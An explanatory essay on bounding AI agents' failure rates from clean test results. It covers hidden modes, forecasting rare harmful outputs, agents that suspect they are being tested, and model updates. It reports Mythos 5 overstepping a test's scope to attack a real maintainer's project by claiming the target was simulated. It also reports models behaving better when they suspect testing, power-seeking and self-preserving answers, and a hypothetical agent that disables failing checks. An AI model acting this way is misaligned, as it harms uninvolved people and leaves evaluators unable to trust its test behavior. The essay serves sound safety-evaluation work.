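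The evaluator can't detect this with Good-Turing. In 10,000 six-step tests with independent failures, the agent has a 53 percent chance of never entering its bad mode. If it never does, and the evaluator labels states by mode, every run has the same label. No state appears exactly once, so the estimated chance of a new state is zero. This is nearly right for the tests, where the true chance is 0.0064 percent, but badly wrong for a deployment with clustered failures. Running more of the same tests would make the estimate more precise, but it still wouldn't apply to deployment.

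*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns* points out that testers of ordinary software typically want to cover a program's inputs and outputs evenly, whereas testers of AI systems want to cover the way people will use the system. Böhme similarly limits the statistical claims to inputs that the fuzzer can generate.

The Good-Turing estimate also leaves out states that appeared in only a few test runs. The bad mode with 15 runs is no longer new, so it adds nothing to the estimate. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) instead estimates how much of deployment falls in states with fewer than a chosen number of test runs. If the evaluator sets that number at 300, the mode counts as a blind spot until it has 300 runs. This is a better measure for a safety argument, although it still relies on test data that resemble deployment.

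Evidence about how an agent behaves in deployment has to come from deployment or similar conditions. An evaluator could sample histories from logs of real work, or release the agent to a small group first. *An Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect* (2026) applies this kind of estimate to beta testing, in which real users find the failures. How well the results apply to later users still depends on whether they behave like the early ones.

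An evaluator can use a monitor to estimate how often a deployed agent enters each mode, if they correct for the monitor's errors. In the earlier example, a warning sign appeared in 50 percent of steps in the bad mode and 5 percent of steps in the normal mode. If it appears in 9.5 percent of deployed steps, about 10 percent of those steps are in the bad mode.

An evaluator who can't estimate how much time the agent spends in a mode should report the bound for that mode, here 18 percent, without multiplying it by a guess. The same bound is appropriate for hostile users, because someone who knows that repeated failure makes the agent dangerous could cause failures on purpose and keep it in the bad mode for an entire session.

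### Forecasting behavior too rare to see

Agents also complete far more tasks in deployment than in testing. An agent might pass 1,000 tests and then complete a million tasks, which by the 3/n formula could include up to 3,000 harmful actions. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to get more information from clean results.

The method measures how likely each prompt is to produce a dangerous answer, which Jones and colleagues call the prompt's elicitation probability. A prompt that produces a refusal on every test might still have a one-in-a-million chance of producing a dangerous answer. For some behaviors, the researchers can calculate this probability directly from the probabilities the model assigns to its words. For others, they have to sample many answers to the same prompt.

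They then look at how the risk of the worst prompts grows with the number of prompts. Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that only one prompt in n reaches or exceeds. For large n, they find that −log Q(n) tends to fall as a power of n, so −log(−log Q(n)) rises linearly with log n. They fit the line to the ten riskiest prompts in the tests and extend it to the size of the deployment.

For example, suppose the riskiest prompt in 100 has an elicitation probability of 10⁻⁶, and the riskiest in 1,000 has one of 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk by a third, and the method assumes that it shrinks by a third with every further tenfold increase:

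| Number of prompts | Elicitation probability of the riskiest | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.0001% | measured |
| 1,000 | 0.01% | measured |
| 10,000 | 0.2% | forecast |
| 100,000 | 1.7% | forecast |
| 1,000,000 | 6.5% | forecast |

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make dangerous substances, using Claude models from 2024. Their forecasts of the worst of 90,000 prompts, made from a sample of 900, were within a factor of ten of the true value 86 percent of the time. Across all sample sizes, 72 percent of forecasts were that close, but the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, so some forecasts were very far off. The method underestimated the risk 34 percent of the time. A simpler method, which fitted a curve to all the prompts instead of only the riskiest, underestimated it 72 percent of the time.

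Jones and colleagues also tested standing instructions that gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet different jobs and personalities. They forecast how likely the model would be to choose power-seeking or self-preserving answers under the worst of these instructions. This is closer to testing a hidden state, because the instructions shape every answer. The forecasts were off by 5 percentage points on average, and by 14 points in the cases that matter most, where no instruction in the test sample had made the bad answer more likely than not. The questions were multiple choice, and the researchers caution that a model might act differently in open-ended work.

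An evaluator could use histories in place of prompts. They would draw 1,000 histories from ordinary use, run the agent many times from each, estimate how often each leads to harm, and extrapolate the trend among the histories with the highest rates.

Extrapolating from a trend in test results would fail on the maintenance agent. The agent never disables the next failing check in its normal mode and always does in its bad mode, so if no test history reaches the bad mode, there is no trend to extend. The evaluator would do better to forecast the strain, which rises with each failure even while the agent's behavior stays the same. The same problem could arise with a language model if its behavior changes sharply at some level of desperation.

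The forecasts also assume that test and deployment prompts come from the same source. Jones and colleagues studied changes in the number of prompts, but not in their type. They suggest updating the forecasts with data from the live system, which would at least reveal a change after it had begun.

### An agent that suspects a test

An agent's belief that it is being tested is another hidden state. It creates an unusual problem because testing can cause it. If an agent behaves well whenever it suspects a test, the tests may mostly measure a mode that rarely occurs in deployment.

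Suppose an agent suspects a test in 99 percent of 3,000 clean runs. Only the other 30 runs show how it behaves when it doesn't suspect one, so the upper bound on its failure rate in that state is about 9.5 percent. If the agent rarely suspects a test in deployment, this is the relevant bound, and the 0.1 percent bound from all 3,000 runs is close to irrelevant.

In July 2026, during a UK AISI test of hacking skills, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack a software project whose maintainer had nothing to do with the test. *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that Mythos 5 went beyond the test's intended scope in 9 of 43 runs. The model had internet access, and the safeguards that Anthropic uses for general release were off, so the 21 percent rate doesn't directly apply to ordinary use.

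In October, UK AISI published *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security Incident* (2026), in which Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues tested eight models in 100 simulated scenarios of the same general kind. Mythos 5 attempted the final step of an unauthorized attack in 60 percent of runs, compared with 0.3 percent for the later Mythos 5.1 and none for Opus 5.5.

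This looks like a large improvement, but the newer Anthropic models also suspected much more often that they were being tested for alignment, meaning whether they act as their developers intend. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore can't confidently credit the improvement to better alignment. The newer models may be safer, better at spotting tests, or both.

An agent can become more dangerous when its beliefs change. Mythos 5 often justified its attacks by claiming, usually on weak evidence, that the target was simulated. For example, it treated signs that the maintainer used AI coding tools as evidence that the maintainer was an AI. The researchers edited the model's summary of its earlier work to add increasing evidence that the maintainer was a real, uninvolved person. With 16 such edits, Mythos 5 continued the attack in every run. When the researchers asked it directly in the same situation,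 it usually answered that an attack would harm a real person.

Asking an agent what it would do may put it in a different hidden state from the one it is in while working on a hard task. Good answers in an interview are therefore weak evidence that it will behave well during such a task.

Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating harmful behavior in a test as important evidence even when the model states that its surroundings aren't real. This is sensible because models sometimes believe the same thing in deployment. They cite an OpenAI report that models showed this belief in 0.76 percent of the company's internal deployment traffic. Harmful behavior in a suspected simulation can therefore predict harm in deployment, but good behavior in a suspected test may be a much weaker predictor of how the model will behave once deployed.

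An evaluator can separate the runs in which the agent shows suspicion from those in which it doesn't and calculate a bound for each group, though the separation will be imperfect. Mythos 5 raised the possibility of an alignment test in only 2 percent of its runs, but when the researchers asked about the purpose afterwards, it identified an alignment test 45 percent of the time. The question may have prompted some of those answers, so the true share of suspicious runs is uncertain.

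More realistic tests would give more assurance. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) describes test runs that models couldn't reliably tell apart from deployment. That is good evidence that the tests reached the unsuspecting mode, although a model may act on a suspicion too weak for it to reliably identify a test.

### When an update changes the agent

A clean result describes the version the evaluator tested. Bhardwaj gives an invented example of a support agent that routes 93 percent of requests correctly on Monday and 71 percent on Wednesday, because the provider has changed the underlying model without notice. An operator in that situation could keep relying on tests of a version that is no longer in use.

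An update can also change how easily an agent enters a mode that the evaluator already knows about. Suppose an update lowers the strain threshold for the maintenance agent's bad mode from 0.7 to 0.6, so that five failures in a row trigger it instead of six. If each step has an independent 20 percent chance of failure, five steps in a row are five times as likely to all fail as six. The agent would behave exactly as before in any test with fewer than five failures.

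Repeating every test after every update is expensive. Bhardwaj estimates that detecting a drop of ten percentage points in an agent's success rate takes about 100 runs per scenario. Fifty scenarios would need 5,000 runs, which would cost $25,000 to $75,000 at $5 to $15 per run. A quick check of 100 runs is much cheaper, but even if every run is clean, the check by itself rules out only failure rates above about 3 percent for the new version.

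The evaluator can save money by first rerunning the histories that reached each known mode and those that stopped just short of one. For the maintenance agent, a test with five failures followed by a failing check would detect the new threshold in a single run. These reruns can't show that the update added no new modes, so some of the budget should go to new random histories. The premise has the strongest support when the operator can keep the deployed version fixed until the next round of tests is done. Even a fixed version can change if its memory grows during use, so the evaluator should also test copies with the kind of memory the agent will have after months of work.

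### What an evaluator should report

A single pass rate conceals most of the information that a reader needs. An evaluator should report results by mode, how the tests reached each mode, and which modes they didn't reach. A report on an invented language-model agent might include this table:

| State | How the tests reached it | Runs | Harmful actions | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calm | Fresh start | 2,485 | 0 | 0.12% |
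| Desperate | Replayed histories of repeated failure | 300 | 0 | 1.0% |
| Desperate | Steering, at the highest reading seen in the replays | 200 | 3 | 3.8% |
| After insults | Scripted conversations | 15 | 0 | 18% |
| Idle after repeated failure | Not reached | 0 | none observed | no bound |

The agent took 3 harmful actions in 3,000 runs, or 0.1 percent, all of them under steering. This could mean that desperation is dangerous and the replays were too mild, or that steering created a state the agent wouldn't enter by itself. The evaluator should keep the table's two rows separate and investigate the difference, which a combined rate would hide.

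Bhardwaj proposes three verdicts for an agent's tests: pass, fail and inconclusive. For most purposes, the verdict on the agent's behavior after insults should be inconclusive, since 15 clean runs are compatible with harm in nearly one run in five. The report should include the idle state even though its safety is unknown, so that an operator knows not to leave the agent idle after a series of failures until someone has tested that state.

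Each row also needs enough detail for another evaluator to repeat the test, including the exact version, the full histories, the contents of any external memory and the number of different scripts. For each row, the evaluator should state how often the agent appeared to suspect a test and what share of deployment they expect the state to account for. If an operator later finds that 5 percent of real conversations include insults, they can multiply that by the 18 percent bound to get a failure rate of up to 0.9 percent from this state alone.
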